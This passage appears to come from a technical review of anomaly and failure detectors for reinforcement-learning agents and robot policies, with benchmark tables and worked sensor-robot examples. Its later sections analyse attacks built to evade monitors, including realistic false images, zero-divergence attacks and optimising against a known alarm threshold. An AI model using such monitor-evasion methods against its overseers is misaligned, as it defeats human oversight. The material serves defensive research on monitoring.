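An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, but a working monitor needs one. Researchers therefore also find the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps and report the share of clean steps that score above it, called the *false-positive rate at 95% detection*. An uninformative score has a rate of about 0.95.

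The table grades the negative log-likelihood of a single reading from the sensor robot.

| Attack | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHED | 0.50 | 100% | 1.1 |
| SWAP | 0.90 | 100% | 1.9 |
| ALWAYS-BLOCKED | 0.95 | 10% | 0.9 |
| REPAINT | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

SWAP has a high AUROC, but flagging every "blocked" reading catches only 90% of attacked runs. Catching 95% would require flagging "clear" readings too, which means flagging every run. REPAINT has a perfect AUROC even though it is harmless, because AUROC measures only how well attacked runs can be told apart from unattacked ones.

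Neither grade reflects how rare faults are. If one step in 1,000 is faulty and a detector catches 95% of faulty steps but also flags 5% of clean ones, only about 2% of its alarms will be correct.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the next alarm. If no alarm comes, the delay runs to the end of the episode. Delays mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags 5% of steps at random will raise an alarm about 20 steps after any fault begins.

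### Scores that rise in every episode

If a score only counts the steps since the episode began and a fault starts at step 166, every score after that point is higher than every score before it. Comparing the two periods then gives an AUROC of 1, even though the score has nothing to do with the fault. Real scores can drift in the same way, for example when a model's prediction errors grow towards the end of an episode.

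*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) controls for this by pairing each faulty episode with a clean one from the same random seed. It compares the scores after the fault begins with clean scores from the same timesteps, so the step counter has an AUROC of 0.5. Drift common to both episodes can't create a difference, but it can hide a small one because the comparison pools all timesteps.

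The control made the largest difference to Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly a trajectory separates from its nearest neighbour in the clean data. When the researchers compared scores from before and after the faults began, its average AUROC was 0.901. The same before-and-after comparison on clean episodes with a pretend fault gave 0.812. When they instead compared the scores after the faults began with clean scores from the same timesteps, the average fell to 0.539.

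Drift can also make a score look worse than it is. The kernel density score had an AUROC of 0.376 on the pretend faults, so it tended to fall during normal episodes. A real fault would have to raise the score by more than this drop to show up in a before-and-after comparison.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander. The agent observes eight numbers (the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and chooses among four engine actions. All episodes used the same trained policy, which had an average return of about 230, a score the researchers describe as solving the task. They fitted the detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began a third of the way through, so the longest possible detection delay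 was 334 steps.

The table gives averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Window statistics | averages, spreads and similar features of recent readings | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | rarity of the state | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
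| Ensemble disagreement | spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | error in restoring a compressed input | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the clean average | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | separation from a neighbouring trajectory | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | accumulated deviation from a clean average | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

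The dynamics ensemble is Haider and colleagues' detector, which scores a transition by its closest predicted outcome. It had the best average, but other detectors did better on five of the faults.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | random errors in every reading | window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | readings drop to zero at random | window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
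| Broken correlation | some readings appear in shuffled order | window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | all readings shift and spread out | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delay | readings arrive up to ten steps late | dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine | the lander often repeats an old action | kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaled motion | every movement is larger | dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297 |
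| Action-conditioned dynamics | movements are larger only when the main engine fires | dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | movements grow larger over 200 steps | dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326 |

Mittag and colleagues applied the five faults from noise to delay only to recordings of normal flights. The lander had already flown using accurate readings, so these faults, unlike observation attacks, could not change its actions or its return. For five of the nine faults, therefore, a high AUROC means that the detector detected a change that did not harm the agent. They injected the other four faults during flight, where the faults could affect everything that followed.

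Kernel density did best where the states themselves became unusual. A regime switch moves every reading away from its normal range. A stuck engine pushes the lander off course into unfamiliar positions, where every later state is rare. The dynamics ensemble gets less signal from a stuck engine. It receives the action the agent commanded, so its prediction is wrong only when the engine does something different.

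Window statistics did best when individual readings could look normal but their sequence did not. Shuffling a reading's values over time keeps the values the same but makes them jump from one step to the next in a way the lander's motion can't produce.

Delayed readings are harder to detect because, like the car's late camera feed, they look normal until compared with the actions. The dynamics ensemble makes this comparison, but it can detect a mismatch only when the recorded command differs from the one that caused the movement and the difference has a visible effect within one step. Scores that ignore actions have even less information, and window statistics reached only 0.533.

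Action-conditioned dynamics had the lowest best score, partly because of how the benchmark labels it. The lander moves abnormally only when the main engine fires, but every step after the fault begins counts as faulty. Suppose the engine fires on 27% of those steps. A score that identified all of these transitions perfectly, but could not distinguish the rest from clean ones, would have an AUROC of

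$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.73 \times 0.5 = 0.635$$

Whether 0.636 is a poor result therefore depends on how often the engine fired. A score that included evidence from earlier steps could do better.

CUSUM did no better than guessing. It is close to optimal when it sums log-likelihood ratios, but this version sums deviations from a clean average. A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so its height is probably far from the average for long stretches of every flight, and the sum can grow large without any fault.

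The dynamics ensemble had the longest average delay because its alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. Scores under a fault were usually higher than clean scores from the same timestep, but often stayed below that threshold. With the action-conditioned dynamics fault, the alarm did not go off in any of the 20 episodes. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores as their threshold, which allows more false alarms, so the delays are not directly comparable. CUSUM had the shortest delay for the action-conditioned fault, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470. Its scores were slightly lower with the fault than without it, so the short delay is not evidence that it detected the fault.

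The results also depend on the size of the fault. When every movement was 15% larger than normal, the dynamics ensemble had an AUROC of 0.608. It reached 0.927 only when movements were 120% larger.

### More tasks and more policies

One policy in one task is a narrow basis for ranking detectors. The same researchers extended the comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* to 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. Before running any detector, they set the size of each fault by how much it changed the data. They could control only noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators this way in all six tasks, so the main averages leave out the two faults that were hardest to detect in the lander.

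The extended study confirmed the need to compare scores at the same timestep. Eight of the 15 detectors, including the dynamics ensemble, gave significant results for pretend faults in clean episodes. Giving a detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no control for drift, but the gain was 0.01 in the full study.

ACTI, a new detector, performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the dynamics ensemble. It compares how probable a transition is forwards and backwards, adjusts for the normal score at that timestep and averages over the last 20 steps. A version without the backward model had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner.

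Averaging helped much more. For medium-sized faults, it raised the AUROC by 0.04 over a single step but added four steps of delay. ACTI's lead over the dynamics ensemble was also largest for the weakest faults, at 0.923 to 0.827, as expected if weak evidence has to build up over several steps. On delayed readings in LunarLander, however, ACTI reached only about 0.68, while kernel density and Mahalanobis distance stayed at 0.51 and 0.50.

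With a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, the dynamics ensemble's average delay was only 12.5 steps, down from 272. Part of that improvement must come from the easier faults. The new threshold also sets off the alarm on about 5% of clean steps, or about 25 times in a normal 500-step flight.

### Two detectors for correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues designed their 2024 detector, DEXTER, for faults that persist from step to step. For each number in the state, it computes hundreds of statistics over a short window, including averages, frequency components and correlations between timesteps. An *isolation forest* then repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to windows that are isolated after only a few splits. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the state to get the final score.

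In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the window, and the similarity between its latest reading and the earlier ones. Training on 45 episodes took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for the dynamics ensemble. They tested each detector on 100 episodes per setting. The first two rows of the table each average over 12 settings, in CartPole and in Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. The last two each average over ten settings of Haider and colleagues' faults, such as altered actions or body mass.

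| Fault | Dynamics ensemble | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Altered actions or physics, Pusher | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Altered actions or physics, Reacher | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

DEEDEE did best on the correlated noise, but not on altered actions or physics. In Reacher, the dynamics ensemble scored 0.95 to 0.99 under severe changes to the robot's actions, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat the dynamics ensemble in all 12 settings with noisy observations, but in one of them they report 0.82 for DEEDEE and 0.87 for the ensemble. They also compared scores from before and after the fault within an episode, so drift may have affected all these values.

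They leave open why two such simple statistics can detect correlation over time. The window average partly explains this. Independent errors largely cancel out, so the average of ten has a standard deviation only 0.32 times that of a single error. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95, as in an example by Nasvytis and colleagues, they cancel much less and the ratio rises to 0.92. The average therefore strays much further from normal, even though the individual errors are no larger.

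These tests also show that AUROC is a poor measure of harm. Nasvytis and colleagues defined light, medium and strong noise as noise that reduces the agent's reward by 1%, 25% and 50%. In CartPole, when the observation noise was correlated between neighbouring steps, DEEDEE's AUROC at these three strengths was 0.90, 0.96 and 0.93. It detected the change in the noise almost as well when the reward fell by 1% as when it fell by half.

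### What a conformal guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues claim that their detector guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. It uses five networks that each reconstruct the next state from a compressed version, given the current state. To set the threshold, the researchers record the networks' errors over many steps in the training environment, sort them and take the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector classifies a transition as off-distribution if all five errors reach the threshold.

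This procedure, *conformal prediction*, provides a guarantee only about normal transitions. If the recorded errors are a large, representative sample and new transitions come from the same distribution, one network's error on a new normal transition reaches the threshold with probability about $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a detector with a single network would flag 95% of normal transitions.

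Abnormal transitions would be flagged at least as often as normal ones only if their errors tend to be at least as large. That is plausible for many faults, but calibration on normal data can't show it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. To reduce them, they use five networks and require all five errors to reach the threshold, but this also weakens the guarantee. Even if abnormal errors are at least as large as normal ones, the detection rate could be as low as $1-5\delta$, or 75% for $\delta = 0.05$.

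Conformal prediction is more useful for limiting false alarms. If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of clean errors, one network flags about 5% of normal transitions, under the same assumptions. The threshold doesn't guarantee how many abnormal transitions the network flags.

Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four tasks. Half were unchanged, a quarter had random changes to the agent's actions and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity. On the episodes with altered physics, their detector's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the dynamics ensemble and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. On the episodes with random action changes, DEXTER did better than their detector in three of the four tasks.

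Some of the altered episodes were nearly normal, which limits how high the AUROC can be. In Ant, for example, the robot's joint strength varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. If all values were equally likely, about one episode in ten was within 5% of normal. This may help explain why the dynamics ensemble scored only 0.65 in their LunarLander tests and 0.87 in those of Mittag and colleagues. An AUROC depends on both the detector and the faults it is tested on, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

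### Faults that an attacker chooses

In these benchmarks, the researchers fixed the faults in advance or drew them at random. An average over nine faults is useful if all nine are about equally likely, as they might be for accidents. An attacker who knows the detector can pick the fault it handles worst. For the dynamics ensemble in LunarLander, that would lower the AUROC from the average of 0.874 to at most 0.636. The attacker could also make the fault more harmful or harder to detect.

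Franzmeyer and colleagues tested optimised attacks, and their monitor, which used the dynamics ensemble, missed nearly all of those designed to look normal. Another detector from the lander benchmark would not help against their zero-divergence attack, because any score computed from the victim's records would have an AUROC of 0.5.

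## Whether a large or small shift indicates failure

People who treat a shift score as a sign of failure usually rely on two premises:

- Researchers have established the agent's competence only on the reference distribution.
- The score measures how far the present situation lies from that distribution.

Concluding that a high shift score indicates failure requires further assumptions, and concluding that a low score indicates safety requires different ones.

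### High scores without failure

An agent may handle a situation well even if nobody has tested it there. A high score indicates failure only if the agent doesn't generalise, and under REPAINT it generalises perfectly.

Experiments with robots give a rough idea of how often an unfamiliar task leads to failure. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training and in 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones. Novelty is therefore evidence of failure, but a monitor that reported a failure on every new task would be wrong in 30% to 60% of runs.

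Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested several scores for predicting failure on five robot tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions. One score was the distance between the policy network's internal summary of the current images and the nearest cluster of summaries from successful runs. This score crossed its alarm threshold in 76% of successful runs. In a chair-pushing task, it did so at the start of almost every run.

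### Low scores without safety

A low score is reassuring only if the score covers everything that affects the outcome. Let $F$ be the event that the agent fails, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of whole trajectories, including the true states, without and with an attack. By the definition of total variation,

$$Q(F) \le P(F) + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the agent normally fails in 1% of runs and the distance is 0.05, it fails in at most 6% of runs under attack. But a monitor usually can't compute this distance because it doesn't receive the true states. MATCHED causes collisions without changing the distribution of readings, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' illusory attacks hide failures in a similar way over many steps. A score averaged over time can also stay tiny when an attack changes only the last, decisive step of a game.

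Low scores can also accompany ordinary failures. Suppose a robot goalkeeper always misses low shots to the left, which made up 1% of the shots in its training. An opponent who shoots there every time will always score. Only the frequency of these shots differs from training, so a monitor that checks each shot separately will not detect the attack.

Of the settings *DistAL* (2026) tested, a task with a pen lid was the hardest for every detector, because the robot grasped correctly and then the grasp slipped, which is difficult to see in an image. A robot can also repeat smooth, consistent movements that never complete its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses separate monitors for erratic behaviour and for lack of progress. It detects erratic behaviour from changes in the action distribution over time, and uses a vision-language model to judge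 whether the robot is making progress.

### A high score as a reason for caution

The best defence of shift scores makes a weaker claim. A high score may justify caution even if the agent will probably succeed. Let $p$ be the probability of failure given the score, $L$ the cost of a failure and $c$ the cost of pausing for a check. If the check would prevent the failure, pausing is worthwhile whenever

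$$pL > c$$

If a surgical robot's failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, a 0.1% chance of failure is enough to justify pausing. If nobody has tested the robot in a situation, its designers may have no grounds for assuming that the chance is smaller.

This is a good argument for pausing, but it still needs some estimate of $p$, and pauses can greatly reduce the agent's return. An attacker can also exploit them. If the sensor robot stops whenever it meets an unfamiliar colour, REPAINT lowers its return from 0.9 to 0 without causing a single false reading. The argument also doesn't justify less caution when the score is low.

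### Whether the shift caused the failure

Even when a score is high and the agent fails, the shift may not be the cause. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend running the same agent with the same random seeds twice, once with a shift that begins at a chosen time and once without. They then compute a *difference-in-differences*:

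$$\big(G^{\text{shift}}_{\text{after}} - G^{\text{shift}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(G^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - G^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

In a deterministic simulator, the two sets of runs are identical until the shift begins, so any difference between them arises afterwards. Fujimoto and colleagues applied the method to attacked Atari images and to teams in which they replaced one agent with another.

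In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) alter one number in an agent's observation at a single moment of CyberStrike, a strategy game, and check whether the agent's action changes. If it does, they simulate the rest of the game without further attacks and compare the ending with that of the unattacked game. This distinguishes attacks that change the result from those that change only an action.

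Both designs can show that an attack caused a loss. They can't show that the *shift* caused it, because their control runs contain no shift at all. An attacked input is unusual, but an attacker has also chosen it to do harm. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs *score-matched controls*, which are inputs with the same shift score that nobody has optimised. They might come from random noise, odd lighting or opponents that move at random. The loss then splits into two parts:

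$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{normal}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{attack}}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{normal}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{control}}]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{control}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{attack}}]\big)$$

The difference between normal and control runs measures the loss from an unoptimised shift with that score, and any further loss in the attacked runs comes from the attacker's choice of shift.

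SWAP makes the robot's sensor read "clear" one time in ten. As a control, take a broken sensor that reads "clear" one time in ten at random, whatever the state of the path. Any score based on the frequencies of the readings is the same in both cases. With the broken sensor, the robot earns

$$0.1 \times \big(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10)\big) = -0.01$$

It therefore loses 0.91 compared with a normal run, while under SWAP it loses 1.9. Slightly less than half of SWAP's damage comes with the changed frequencies, and the rest arises because the attacker matches each false reading to the state of the path. For MATCHED, unattacked runs already have the same score, so the whole loss of 1.1 comes from the attacker's choice.

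The result depends on the choice of controls. If nine paths in ten were blocked and the sensor worked, the readings would again have the same frequencies as under SWAP. The robot would then earn 0.1, a drop of 0.8, without making a mistake. A researcher should therefore try several kinds of control and compare each return with the best possible return in that situation.

Existing experiments only approximate this design. In their tests, both Korkmaz and Zhang's team matched random noise to the size of the attacker's changes rather than to a shift score. Gleave and colleagues came closer with random opponents, which made most victims' activations almost as improbable as the adversary did but rarely won. For those victims, a shift of roughly that size was not enough to cause defeat.

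### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks and gives false alarms in 3% of normal episodes, the rate that Franzmeyer and colleagues chose. If an attacker interferes with one episode in 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999} \approx 0.031$$

In 100,000 episodes, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Even so, an alarm increases the probability that an episode contains an attack about 30-fold. If every attack would cause a failure that a pause prevents, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile when a failure does more than about 33 times as much harm as a pause.

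The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Adding a second detector with the same error rates would also be enough if the operator acted only when both raised an alarm and their errors were independent. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the same harmless but unfamiliar input could set off both detectors.

### Detectors that predict failure

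Since 2025, several groups have built monitors to predict whether a robot's current attempt will fail. These robots mostly learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, and the tests involved no attacker, but the results show how closely shift correlates with failure.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores that need no examples of failure. The paper's own score uses a network that turns observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise, and it is high when a new observation produces unusually large noise values. The best scores averaged about 76% *balanced accuracy* in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged, and guessing gives 50%.

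On the real robots, thresholds set on normal runs often failed when the starting situation was new, such as a towel of an unfamiliar colour. Many scores then flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues observe that these successes were often slow or jerky and suggest they should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a towel-folding robot, but changing the definition of failure after seeing the scores can make almost any shift score look accurate.

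In their tests, the score often jumped when the robot dropped an object, because this failure produced a scene unlike any in the successful runs. Shift and failure can therefore be correlated even if shift never causes failure. A monitor can still use the correlation, but its warning may come too late.

Römer and colleagues combined a score for unfamiliar observations with the entropy of the actions that the policy samples, which is high when those actions vary widely. Their monitor raises an alarm only if both are high. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 across five tasks, compared with 0.67 for unfamiliarity alone and 0.74 for action entropy alone. They chose some of the monitor's settings using results on the same tasks, so it may do worse on new ones. They also found that adding up a score over the whole run detects failures mostly because failed runs last longer.

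The combined monitor flagged 91% of failures and 35% of successes. If half of all attempts fail, 72% of its alarms are correct. If the robot failed only once in 100 attempts, 2.6% of its alarms would be correct at the same rates.

*SAFE* trained a detector on the internal activations of vision-language-action models from successful and failed runs. The table gives AUROCs on tasks left out of the detector's training. It compares the best of six distance and density scores in each setting with the better of SAFE's two versions.

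| Robot policy and benchmark | Best distance or density score | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Averaged over the four settings, SAFE's better version reached 0.78 and the best single distance score reached 0.74. Most of this lead comes from SimplerEnv. On familiar tasks, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.81.

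*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in accuracy on new tasks. With OpenVLA, five distance and density scores had balanced accuracies between 0.53 and 0.76 on familiar tasks, but only 0.49 to 0.64 on new ones. Their own detector learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so training doesn't treat every step as a mistake, but pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful ones. They report that it outperformed all the other methods on familiar and new tasks.

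Other results favour shift scores. In *DistAL*, the distance to the nearest familiar images predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.82 per run, compared with 0.79 for a likelihood score and 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends Mahalanobis distance in the network's last layer as a good default because it needs no additional training. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) argues that density scores memorise the training tasks and that trained detectors need labels and transfer poorly. It proposes estimating the robot's progress from the policy's activations instead.

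Shift scores help predict accidental failures, especially on familiar tasks. But even at an AUROC of 0.82, a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one 18% of the time. Training on failures seems to help most on new tasks, though not in every setting.

### False images that look real

An attacker can try to make an agent fail while keeping its inputs ordinary in appearance. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, presents an attack called SHIFT, which uses an image-generating model to show the agent realistic false frames. For example, a self-driving car approaching a crossing might receive images with a pedestrian removed.

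Sun and colleagues require a false image to be realistic, which they define as within a small distance of some image the environment can produce. They also want it to change the meaning of the scene, to be a possible continuation of what the victim has already observed, and to stay close to the true image. No version of SHIFT fully achieves all four. SHIFT-O follows the true history and alters part of the scene, so an object may vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I continues the victim's false history, for example by showing that the car has already passed the crossing, but a single true frame would expose it.

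These properties are hard to compute, so the researchers used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to approximate realism and the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames to approximate consistency over time. The table gives results for attacks on an agent that plays Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and uses an image model to clean up its observations. An undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The first two attacks change each pixel by at most 15/255.

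| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Distance between frames (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 |
| PA-AD (learned attack) | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 |

The two most harmful attacks have by far the lowest reconstruction errors, so a monitor that treated high error as a sign of failure would rank them as the least harmful. The share of changed actions is a better but imperfect guide. Rotation changes more actions than SHIFT-O but does less damage, which can happen because some changed actions do much more harm than others.

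The errors are low partly because SHIFT adjusts its images to reduce an autoencoder's error, and Sun and colleagues then score the images with the same autoencoder. A separately trained autoencoder would be a fairer test. SHIFT's errors may even be lower than those of unaltered frames. A PGD attack limited to 1/255 per pixel had an error of 3.45, and such a small change probably accounts for little of that error. If unaltered frames have errors of about 3, a monitor that also flagged unusually low errors might catch SHIFT.

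Two detectors based on the distance between consecutive frames missed both versions of SHIFT and the rotation. A classifier for generated images recognised 95% to 98% of ordinary generated frames but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's frames. It was trained on the ordinary kind, so retraining it on SHIFT's frames might help.

The attacker in these tests knew the victim's policy and defences and saw the true state at every step. Each result is an average of ten runs. SHIFT-I reduced all the agents in Pong to nearly the lowest possible score, but in Freeway two of the five defended agents kept more than half of their normal score against every version of the attack tested.

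### Legal positions in Go

An attacker can beat a Go program even when the program sees the true board and every position is legal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that its adversaries win by exploiting blind spots, not by playing strong Go. The program they attacked, KataGo, had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses, so the positions that expose them are probably rare in ordinary play. But rarity alone can't explain the defeats, because most Go games soon reach a position that has never occurred before, and KataGo usually plays such positions extremely well.

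The victim's own confidence can also be misleading. When an adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, the program's estimate of the outcome was typically off by about 223 points, on a board with 361 points. A monitor that relied on this estimate would presumably have detected no problem.

To test whether the strangeness of the positions causes KataGo's defeats, a researcher could have both sides play random legal moves until the position was as improbable as those in the adversary's games, then have KataGo play on against a normal opponent. If KataGo played well from there, that degree of improbability would not be enough to explain the defeats.

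Developers have tried to defend KataGo by training it on adversarial games. An announcement cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the program as partially resistant to attacks that use cyclic groups (stones connected in a closed loop). Another defence, ResTNet, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Training an agent against an attack adds the attack's positions to the reference distribution, so their shift scores should fall, but lower scores don't show that the agent is safe. The original adversary no longer confused Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, but new adversaries beat it in another way.

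### When attackers optimise against the score

SHIFT lowers an anomaly score while it increases the harm. Any attacker who knows the monitor's score $S$ and alarm threshold $h$ can try to do the same by solving

$$\max_{\nu} \; \text{loss}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\nu) \le h$$

The *residual loss* is the largest loss an attacker can cause without setting off the alarm. A high AUROC on attacks that ignore the detector's score does not limit this loss.

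Without a monitor, the worst attack on the sensor robot is SWAP, which causes a loss of 1.9. If a monitor checks the long-run frequencies of the readings, the attacker has to balance false "clear" readings with false "blocked" ones. The worst remaining attack is MATCHED, so the residual loss is 1.1.

A monitor that combines two scores can reduce the residual loss further. Römer and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm only when both scores are high. This works well for accidents, since it left 65% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 5% when either score could raise the alarm. However, an attacker can evade it by keeping just one score low. Raising an alarm when either score is high closes this loophole but causes many more false alarms.

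Independent evidence is better than another score computed from the same observations. If the robot has the second sensor described earlier, which is wrong at random 10% of the time, the monitor can check how often each pair of readings occurs. If the attacker can neither read nor alter that sensor, any false readings from the first sensor change these frequencies. The residual loss is then zero, although the monitor needs time to notice small changes.

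If the attacker can *read* the second sensor, the residual loss goes back up to 1.1, even though the attacker can't alter it. The attacker then chooses the first sensor's readings as follows:

| True path | Second sensor | Probability | First sensor under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.81 | "blocked" in 0.01, otherwise "clear" |
| blocked | clear | 0.01 | "clear" |
| clear | blocked | 0.09 | "blocked" |
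| blocked | blocked | 0.09 | "clear" |

The attack does not change how often each pair of readings occurs, yet the robot drives into every blocked path. Evidence from another source therefore has to be secret from the attacker as well as independent.

The measure could also weight changes by how much they could reduce the agent's return. The SHIFT attack does something similar when it can attack only some of the steps, picking those with the largest gap between the values of the best and worst actions.

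A monitor can compute the same gap, but only from the observations it receives, which the attacker may have altered. In the sensor example, the gap is 10 for a "blocked" reading and 1 for a "clear" reading. Under MATCHED, the monitor would give the most weight to false "blocked" readings, which each reduce the robot's reward by 1, and the least to false "clear" readings, which each reduce it by 10. Similarly, a false image without the pedestrian makes braking look unimportant.

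Occasional checks against a trusted source avoid this problem if the attacker can't predict them. Suppose an operator compares a random 1% of frames with a camera that the attacker can't reach. SHIFT-I would then last 100 steps on average before a check exposed it. If the car crashes within 20 steps, the chance of catching the attack in time is only

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

so the operator has to choose the checking rate according to how quickly harm can happen.

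A researcher who proposes a new score can train an attacker against it and report the loss that remains at a stated false-alarm rate. This gives only a lower bound on that loss, because a stronger attacker might cause a larger one.
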